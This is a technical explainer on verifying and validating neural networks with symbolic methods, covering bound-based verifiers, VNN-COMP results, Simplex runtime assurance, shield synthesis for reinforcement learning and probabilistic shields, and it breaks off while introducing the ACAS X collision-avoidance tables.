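# How symbolic rules and policies help to verify and validate neural networks

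## Why neural networks are hard to verify, and what a symbolic layer can add

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network is hard to verify because nobody writes down the rule it follows. A reviewer can check a conventional program against its requirements line by line, but cannot do this with a list of parameters. Some researchers build tools that prove facts about networks directly. Others combine networks with explicit rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, and many projects now do both.

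### A learned cruise controller

Suppose a carmaker trains a network on recordings of human drivers. The network, which is the system's neural component, takes the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, and outputs an acceleration. The engineers may add a symbolic layer around it, made of explicit rules, logic, tables or programs that people and proof tools can read. One such rule is "If the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, brake." A symbolic policy is an explicit rule, table or program that fixes which actions the system may or must take in each state.

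A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the cruise controller, it might be that the gap never falls below five metres, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the system and the specification serve people in actual use. A controller that never moves off from a standstill keeps its distance and passes verification, but no buyer would want it. The specification may also be inadequate, since five metres may be too little on a wet road. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, defining verification as comparing design and implementation with the requirements, and validation as establishing that the system delivers the desired result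 accurately enough.

### How a network verifier works

Testing alone cannot verify a network, because the inputs are continuous and even a million simulated drives leave some of them untested. A network verifier checks a whole set of inputs. The user supplies the network, the set of inputs (usually a box, meaning a range for each input) and a condition on the outputs. For the cruise controller, the condition might be that the network brakes at every gap between five and ten metres and every speed above 20 metres per second. The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks it.

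Neural networks are hard to verify because of their activation functions. The most common, the ReLU, passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If every ReLU stayed in one of these two states, the network would be linear and standard methods could verify it quickly. Over a whole box of inputs, however, each unit may take either state, so *n* units give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

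Verification can sometimes avoid the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm lets units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repair fails. Many units never needed a split, so Katz and colleagues could prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

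The leading tools now work with bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method for the strongest of them. Suppose the input *x* of a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. The verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

α*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any α between 0 and 1.

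It then works backwards from the output, replacing ReLUs with lines layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the inputs that lies below the network's output everywhere in the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box can be found with simple arithmetic. If that minimum is above zero, the output is above zero throughout the box. When the output is chosen suitably, this is the property the user wanted.

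A single unit shows how a proof can fail because the lower bound is too loose. Take *F*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 0.5*x* + 0.2 for *x* between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.2, at zero. With α = 0 the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.5*x*, which drops to −0.3 at *x* = 1, so the verifier can't prove that *F* is positive. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.2 everywhere, which completes the proof. Splitting the range at zero also works, because the ReLU is exactly linear on each half. In a real network thousands of units share the same inputs, and there may be no choice of slopes that works. Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the property. If it finds none, it tunes the slopes, and where that fails it splits the box into pieces and starts again on each, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. The result is "verified", "falsified"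 or, when time runs out, "unknown".

### From one decision to a whole drive

So far the proof covers a single decision. This is open-loop verification, which relates the network's inputs to its outputs and leaves out the car. The five-metre specification, however, is about the gap over time. When the network brakes, the speeds and the gap change, and the new values become its next inputs. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network and the physical system acting together. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the example of a network that must keep a car at a safe distance over some period. An open-loop proof that the network always brakes when the gap is below ten metres would not be enough, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared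 needs 56 metres to stop.

A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of the car, usually an equation that gives the next state from the present state and the action. Li and colleagues describe two methods that use such a model. One is reachability analysis, in which the verifier takes a box of starting states, computes a box that bounds the states after one step, and repeats the process from the new box. Each computed box is a little too large, and the excess carries over to the next step, so over a long drive the proof can fail even though the car is safe.

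The other route uses a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. Proving once that the quantity always shrinks within a region covers every later step too, provided the system never leaves that region. Such regions are seldom boxes, so Li and colleagues prove, over a surrounding box, that if the state lies in the region, the quantity shrinks. Both routes give a theorem about the model, and validation is still needed to check whether the model resembles the car.

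### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can prove

Verification researchers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP, where each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025, one of which withdrew, and that alpha-beta-CROWN came first on 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of these instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, a tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

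| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | Correct advisory throughout a region of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Lyapunov condition | 80 of 80 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when selected pixels vary | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when every pixel shifts by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
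| Classifiers with training for provable robustness | not given | Same label when every pixel shifts slightly | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign readers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label when every pixel shifts slightly | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every instance for a network of 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third for transformers two thousand times smaller. Because of how the method works, difficulty depends instead on how many units the box leaves undecided and how far the network's operations are from linear. The results also depend on how the instances were selected. The proposer of the 60 robust-training instances deliberately included 18 that alpha-beta-CROWN had already failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

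One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark probably wouldn't expose a false proof, because its proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples. ACT also had ten wrong results or missing counterexamples elsewhere in the competition.

The quadrotor result is also conditional. A second small network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, replaced them so that the verifier had to handle only ReLUs. The 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples apply to that approximation.

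One benchmark was called adaptive cruise control, although Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe its network or properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the property in 34 of the 50 instances and found counterexamples in the other 16. Two other tools each had 17 counterexamples accepted. At least one instance must therefore have both a proof and an accepted counterexample, yet no tool lost points. The most likely explanation is rounding. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with finite precision, and under the 2026 rules a counterexample earns full points even if it misses the output condition by up to 0.0001. A safety margin in the specification would absorb a discrepancy of that size.

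The competition has a language benchmark, safeNLP, with 1,080 instances. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units uses them to sort the sentences, for instance by whether they ask if the speaker is a robot. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every instance, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs cover the small classifier on boxes in a 30-dimensional space, but not the language model that produces the numbers.

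Verification also requires a precisely stated property, and for pictures or text nobody knows how to write down the property that people care about. Faster tools will not solve this problem. For example, verifying that every image of a pedestrian gets the label "pedestrian" would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Most image benchmarks instead check robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture do not change its label, but a network can be robust in this sense and still consistently give the wrong label.

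### Where a symbolic layer comes in

Explicit rules can enter the system at several points, and the choice decides what remains to be proved.

- The layer can check every action as it comes, which makes a proof about the network unnecessary. In the car, a shield (a symbolic layer that blocks or replaces dangerous actions) brakes whenever the network's command would leave too little room to stop.
- It can supply the property to prove. Engineers derive the safe accelerations for each state from a proven braking rule, and a verifier checks that the network's output always lies among them.
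- It can limit where a proof is needed. If a simple verified program takes over below 20 metres per second, the proof about the network has to cover only higher speeds.
- It can replace the network by something readable. Engineers train a decision tree to imitate the cruise network, verify the tree and install it in the car.
- It can shape training. The training procedure penalises accelerations that break the safe-distance rule, and the finished network breaks it less often.

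A training penalty guarantees nothing by itself, because it only discourages violations and somebody still has to verify the trained network. The proof about the decision tree holds for the car only while the tree is driving. If the network stays in control and the tree serves as an explanation, the proof doesn't cover the cases where the two disagree. The shield comes closest to a guarantee that holds whatever the network does, but it depends on measuring the gap correctly, and in many cars another network makes that measurement.

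A symbolic layer can also be hard to verify, even though people can read it. Renkhoff and colleagues point out that a truth table can settle any formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but its length grows exponentially with the number of variables, just as the number of ReLU cases does with the number of ReLUs. For first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no general procedure can settle every formula.

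Correct reasoning can also lead to false conclusions when the premises are wrong. For example, a proof tool would accept the inference from "all animals are birds" and "all dogs are animals" to "all dogs are birds". Some systems tolerate a degree of error in their symbolic part. Renkhoff and colleagues cite an image-recognition system that uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts about how categories relate. The system tolerated some noise in the graph, but its answers were almost guesses when the graph was random.

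### How much the 2024 survey establishes

Renkhoff and colleagues examined how far such combinations ease verification and validation, and found no earlier survey of the question. They sort the combinations into three architectures, following a scheme from Yu and colleagues. In "learning for reasoning", the symbolic part solves the problem, and the network helps by narrowing the search or turning raw data into symbols. For example, a network detects a car 30 metres away in a camera image, and a rule determines whether to brake. In "reasoning for learning", the network solves the problem, while the symbolic part guides its training or restricts its outputs. In "learning-reasoning", the two parts continually exchange results.

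The scheme classifies methods by the flow of information, not by the strength of their guarantees, so shields that give a driver the same protection can fall into different categories. The survey classifies a shield as learning for reasoning if it corrects the network's actions, as learning-reasoning if it also informs the network of each correction, and as reasoning for learning if it removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses.

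The survey's main evidence is a table of six applications, with a benefit for each.

| Application | Architecture | Benefit claimed |
|---|---|---|
| A safety policy checks actions while a network learns by trial and error | Learning-reasoning | More correct and robust, because outputs are safe |
| A shield restricts or overrides a network's decisions | Learning for reasoning, or learning-reasoning | More correct and robust |
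| A decision tree takes its rules from a network's decisions | Learning for reasoning | More valid, through interpretability |
| A system learns control policies in the form of programs | Learning for reasoning | More valid, through interpretability |
| A network describes three-dimensional objects as readable code | Fits none | More valid, through interpretability |
| Logical specifications guide what a network learns from video | Learning-reasoning | Learning results open to a check against the specifications |

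Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that neurosymbolic AI has great potential to ease verification and validation. They find existing methods partly sufficient for testing the neural and symbolic parts separately, and call for frameworks that test the whole system. They could not name an existing framework that would apply to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that pairs a network with a tree search.

Six chosen examples can show that an approach is possible, but not how often it works or what resources it requires, and the survey gives few measurements. It reports that the first application in the table did better than one standard learning method on seven of ten benchmarks and better than another on four, but these results don't measure whether anyone found the system easier to verify.

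The three rows on interpretability are weaker still. Renkhoff and colleagues define validation as ensuring that a system delivers the desired result, and then count readability as a gain in validity. They don't cite a test for any of the three in which people caught a fault by reading the tree or the code that they would otherwise have missed. Readability may well help people catch such faults, but that is an empirical question the survey doesn't answer.

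Mättas, Järv and Tammet take more care on this point in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, a later and much larger review. It covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, with 313 entries drawn from 152 papers. They include a system only if its symbolic operations are directly involved in training or inference, and they label the evidence as measured, formal, claimed or not evaluated. By that standard, the three interpretability benefits, as the 2024 table states them, would be labelled claimed. The shield could be labelled formal, because its guarantee follows from a proof whose assumptions a reader can list and dispute.

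## Proofs that hold whatever the network does

The Simplex architecture takes control away from the network when danger is near, and a shield restricts the actions open to it. Both designs come with proofs that the whole system stays safe under any sequence of actions the network might choose. Because these proofs do not depend on the network's parameters, they cover the network before, during and after training, and engineers can retrain or replace it without proving anything again. But the proofs rely on assumptions about everything else, including the physics, the sensors and the computer that runs the symbolic layer.

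### The Simplex architecture

Engineers used Simplex before they applied it to neural networks. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while it was running.

The architecture has four parts. An untrusted controller, here the network, performs well but has no guarantee. A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A runtime monitor checks, while the system runs, whether the network's next action could lead to danger. A switch then passes on the network's action or the fallback controller's. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the network's authority over the machine depends on the monitor, however capable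 the network is.

The proof depends on when the monitor switches. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. It defines the recoverable states as a set *R* of admissible states such that the fallback controller, starting anywhere in *R*, keeps the system in *R*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash. For a car heading straight at a wall, with speed *v*, distance *x* and maximum braking *a*, the recoverable states are those with *v*² ≤ 2*ax*. At 30 metres per second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, this gives the 56 metres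 that the cruise controller needed.

Suppose the system starts in *R*, and the monitor passes on the network's action only if the next state is certain to lie in *R*. If the monitor blocks the action, the fallback controller acts from a state in *R*, so by the definition of *R* the next state is also in *R*. The system therefore stays in *R* at every step, whatever the network outputs. If the monitor intervened only after the system had left *R*, the fallback controller might be unable to recover, and this proof would not hold.

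A real monitor checks at intervals, so it must allow for what can happen between two checks. Suppose it runs every tenth of a second, and the network can accelerate the car at up to 3 metres per second squared. In one interval, a car at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres and can reach 30.3 metres per second. It then needs another 57 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch at about 60 metres.

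*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also depends on the computer, which must run the monitor and the fallback controller correctly in every control cycle. If the operating system crashes and stops either one, the machine is unprotected.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back. If it does so as soon as the system is safe again, control may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. Chatter can wear out actuators and jolt passengers. A latched system avoids it by leaving the fallback controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the machine reaching a particular configuration or a human operator approving the return.

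The fallback controller doesn't have to finish the task. It can stop a car, for example, or fly an aeroplane in circles. But a network that constantly triggers the fallback is of little use, even if the system is safe, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### From a written rule to a shield

A Simplex designer starts with a fallback controller and works out where it can recover, whereas in shield synthesis an algorithm takes the specification and computes every safe action in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shield synthesis to reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a network or another learning program) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

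One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds.

The engineers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). The rule about closing the valve is

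G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that whenever the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for two further steps. These are safety specifications, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. A standard procedure translates them into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one event at a time and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks a rule. Its other states record the little history that the rules require, such as how long ago the valve moved.

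A second automaton models the environment by listing which water levels can follow which actions. It may be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

The algorithm combines the two automata into a safety game, in which each state is a pair of automaton states. The environment picks the next observation, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if the specification automaton ever reaches its error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

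The winning region *W* is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with the set *W*₀ of all states that are not errors and repeatedly removes the losing ones:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = { *g* in *W*ᵢ : for every observation *l* there is an action *a* with δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) in *W*ᵢ },

where δ gives the next state of the game. Since the game is finite, a round eventually comes in which there is nothing left to remove, and the remaining states are *W*. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in *W*.

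For the tank, the resulting shield never opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and may let in six litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100. The algorithm derived the 93-litre limit from the rules and the model; it was not written into the specification.

### A vehicle and a wall

A smaller game can be solved by hand. A vehicle is *d* cells from a wall and has a speed from 0 to 3. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves toward the wall by as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if *d* reaches 0 or less.

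The first round removes the states from which every move crashes immediately. Written as (distance, speed), these are (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3). At (1,2), for example, even braking to speed 1 takes the vehicle into the wall. The second round removes (3,3), because its best move is to brake to speed 2, which leads to (1,2). The third round removes nothing. From (4,3), for instance, the vehicle can brake to (2,2), then to (1,1), and then stop.

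| Speed | Smallest distance in the winning region | Smallest distance from which the shield permits a move at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

The last column follows from the one before it. A move at speed 3 covers three cells and must leave at least four, so the shield forbids accelerating from speed 2 to speed 3 when *d* is below 7. If the vehicle did so at *d* = 6, it would reach (3,3) undamaged, and a monitor that checked only for collisions on the next move would not flag the move. But the vehicle would hit the wall two steps later, even with full braking.

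A Simplex system with a fallback controller that always brakes has the same recoverable states but reacts differently. If the network proposes to accelerate at (6,2), the fallback controller takes over and brakes to speed 1, whereas a shield would also allow the vehicle to stay at speed 2. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*: Simplex substitutes one particular safe action, while a shield lets the agent choose any safe action. The Simplex monitor also depends on how good the fallback controller is. If the controller took one step to engage and the vehicle kept its speed during that step, the monitor would have to forbid speed 3 at any distance below ten cells.

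### What the theorem guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every sequence of events the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together satisfies the specification, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof is by induction, as for Simplex. The system starts in *W*, every state in *W* has an action that leads back into *W*, and the shield permits only such actions. If the starting state lies outside *W*, no shield exists for that specification.

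The theorem's guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves as the model allows. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", where the controller counts as the winner whatever happens next.

A shield that kept the vehicle parked would also be correct, so Alshiekh and colleagues add the aim of minimal interference, meaning the shield should block an action only when it has to. They prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Interference is minimal only relative to the model, because a coarser model is consistent with more environments and so its shield blocks more actions.

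### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee.

With a pre-shield, the agent chooses among the safe actions by its own preferences, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield works even with a trained network that cannot be altered. In the basic construction, however, it may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, including one that is useless for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first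 safe one.

In either case, the guarantee holds only for the network and shield together. Post-shielding may hide the consequences of unsafe actions from the learning algorithm, so the trained network may still choose them. In most of their experiments, Könighofer and colleagues found that agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one.

### The first experiments with shielded learning

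Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulation on a desktop computer.

| Task | Rules that the shield enforced | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into a wall | 2 seconds |
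| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface early without any divers | Not given |
| Hot-water tank | No overflow or running dry, and three seconds between valve changes | Under 1 second |

They report no violations by shielded agents, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also performed their tasks at least as well as the unshielded ones.

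The theorem predicts the absence of violations, so it is more informative that the shields were quick to compute and left the agents enough freedom to do their tasks. The experiments did not test the theorem's assumptions. In the grid worlds, the model of the environment was exact. In Seaquest, the network's only input was the screen, but the shield used the simulator's internal state to read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers, which a real submarine would need sensors to measure.

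### A correct model of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues see the need for a model as their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable because whether an action is safe depends on what it leads to. A cautious engineer can include everything that might happen in the model, but the shield may then block almost every action. Suppose the vehicle's brakes sometimes fail. In a worst-case model they may fail every time, so every moving state is a losing one, and the shield never lets the vehicle start moving.

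Probabilistic shields account for how likely each outcome is. A vehicle at (4,3) must brake successfully three times in a row to avoid crashing. If the brakes fail independently one time in ten, its risk of crashing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. At (2,1) it crashes only if the brakes fail twice, a probability of 1%. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced shields based on such calculations and tested them on Pac-Man and simulated service robots. These shields block an action if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest action available.

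However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes a 5% risk of failure 14 times will more likely than not fail at least once. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, acknowledges that a shield may allow the same risky action at every step, so that the agent exceeds the limit in the specification.

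Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a risk budget. The agent starts with a budget *p*, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Whenever it takes an action, it must divide its remaining budget *q* among the possible next states. If α(*s*′) is the budget for the next state *s*′, the shield requires that

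Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) α(*s*′) ≤ *q* and α(*s*′) ≥ β(*s*′),

where P is the probability of each next state and β is an upper bound on the risk that remains there even with the safest behaviour. An agent with a budget of 5% and two equally likely next states could assign 10% to one and nothing to the other, provided that the second has a course of action without risk.

The guarantee follows from these two conditions. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the agent can reach it only with a budget of 1. The average budget never rises above *p*, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed *p*. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this bound holds during training and afterwards, and that the shield does not rule out the best safe policy. They tested the method in simulations, the largest a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states. The agents stayed within their limits throughout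 but usually learned a little more slowly than agents without a shield.

However, part of the original theorem fails once the specification allows some risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield then can't always both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the specification allows a 50% risk of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both does not. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no way to determine what the agent would have done in the right one. The budget method avoids this problem by making the agent divide up its risk in advance.

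Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations that did not arise. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is respected. They also construct shields that use past runs to learn which risks to permit. These stay safe and permit considerably more actions than the pessimistic shield.

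All these calculations assume that the probabilities are right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though one that most work on shielding shares. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that instead estimates the model during training and updates the shield to match. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model and learns to estimate the risk directly, but its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. The proof therefore depends again on something learned, which was part of the original problem.

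### Accurate sensing

A shield acts on the measured state, which may differ from the true one. If the vehicle's sensor reads 7 cells when the wall is 6 cells away, the shield permits the fatal acceleration to speed 3. If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than one cell, they can require a reading of at least 8. Such a bound is much harder to find when the measurement comes from a camera and a second neural network. According to the 2025 review, a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

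Three methods partly address sensor errors. Engineers can compute a cautious shield that permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the measurements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that take noisy readings and weigh each action by how likely it is to be safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by combining a learned perception system with a safety-oriented one. The first two methods still require engineers to know how the sensors go wrong.

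### A safe action in every state

A shield can fail even with a perfect model and perfect sensors if the system reaches a state in which every action breaks some rule. Shield synthesis on a finite game excludes such states automatically. But robots have continuous positions and speeds, and engineers often write their safety rules by hand.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield proper if it can always supply an action that satisfies the specification. This requires the specification to be realizable, meaning that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. They write the rules in an extension of temporal logic that includes real numbers, and use a solver to check realizability before deploying the robot. The check may never finish for the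 full language, but they prove that it always finishes if the current state and action determine the next values of the variables in the rules.

Their main test was a simulated robot that finds its way among obstacles using a lidar, a sensor that measures distances in a fixed set of directions. One group of rules prevented collisions, for example by forbidding a right turn if any reading was below a threshold. Another rule kept the robot from going round in circles by forbidding it to repeat an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. These rules can conflict, because a robot that has recently tried every collision-free action in one place has no permitted action left. In one configuration, the shield found a safe action throughout 500 test episodes, but the solver proved that in some situations it would find none.

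Kim and colleagues then tried the collision rules on five policies, including one that they had made dangerous by cutting off its lidar data. Without a shield, this policy crashed in 78% of its runs, and the other four in 1% to 4%. With the shield, none crashed. This is a good test of the claim that safety does not depend on the network's quality. Quality still matters for reaching the target, which the dangerous policy did in only 40% of its shielded runs. Adding the rule against circling and an optimiser that picks the safe action closest to the network's choice raised this to 69%, but about 1% of the runs then ended in a collision because the lidar has too few beams to detect every obstacle.

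The simulated robot was also easier to protect than a car. It moves only as far as its latest command specifies, so checking the next step is enough to prevent a collision. A vehicle that takes several steps to stop would need rules that cover more than the next step, like those for the vehicle and the wall.

When some states have no safe action, engineers can use a weaker guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available, so that the shield never blocks every action. In a bad enough situation, however, even the safest action may be very risky.

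### A manageable number of states

An algorithm can solve a safety game in time proportional to the game's size, according to the 2025 review, but that size grows exponentially with the number of things in the model. A vehicle with ten possible cells and four possible speeds has 40 states, two such vehicles have 1,600 joint states, and six have about four billion. According to the review, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

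The most common remedy is to leave out of the model anything that does not affect safety. For example, the Pac-Man model of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignores the coins. Engineers can also activate the shield only in regions where a verifier has failed to prove the network safe, or derive the monitor from a control envelope, which is a proven policy that allows a choice of safe actions in each state.

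Könighofer and colleagues use the time between two decisions to analyse the states that the agent could reach soon, instead of computing the whole shield in advance. They tested this online shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the agent makes decisions only at crossings. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second in all 200 measurements. In a similar earlier study, computing a shield in advance took about six hours, although it looked only 10 steps ahead.

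Online shielding gives a weaker guarantee because it looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can let the agent enter a situation it can't escape. If the vehicle at (6,2) accelerates, it crashes on the third move, so a shield that looks two moves ahead would allow it to accelerate. The computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Könighofer and colleagues can't give an upper limit for it. They recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the result, which a robot at the end of a corridor can usually do but a car on a motorway can't.

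In Simplex, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the state that the network's action would produce, and check that it ends somewhere safe. This takes less computation than analysing every possible future, because the monitor simulates only one path. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method also works better in changing surroundings, but that the prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. The monitor may also reject an action after which a different manoeuvre would have reached safety.

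### Where shielding stands

Researchers first applied shielded learning to computer games, and the 2025 review describes its use in robotics and autonomous driving as recent first steps. The review demonstrates shielding in simulations of a delivery drone. In one simulation, each gust of wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allows no risk within the next 20 steps sends the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allow a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone does.

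The open problems listed in the review include building a reliable model of the world, keeping guarantees valid as the world changes, and making probabilistic guarantees meaningful. Progress on these has been uneven. Heck and colleagues have since clarified what probabilistic shields can and can't guarantee, and software has made shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in a model of a simulated grid world and gives the learning algorithm a list of permitted actions at each step. To use such a tool on a real street, engineers would first have to build the model from measurements.

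## Checking a network against a reference table and correcting its errors

A shield only rules out unsafe actions, so engineers can build one without knowing the best action. For aircraft collision avoidance, though, they have a table that gives the required advice for every situation it covers. This table is a symbolic policy. It is too large for an aircraft's computer, so researchers have trained small networks to reproduce it. They can compare each network with the table, find the network's errors and store the correct advice alongside it. The resulting guarantee applies only to that network, so engineers must repeat the comparison whenever they retrain it.

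### The ACAS X tables and their networks

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that TCAS II gives only vertical advice and sometimes raises false alarms, which can erode pilots' trust. The successor to TCAS II is ACAS X, a family of systems. ACAS Xa gives vertical advice and is meant to replace TCAS II directly, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal advice. The horizontal part can output five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

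The designers of ACAS X used a program to generate this advice. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to various next states with known probabilities, and the program computed a score for every advisory in every state. In the horizontal system, a state consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system looks up the scores for the current state once a second and issues the advisory with the best one.

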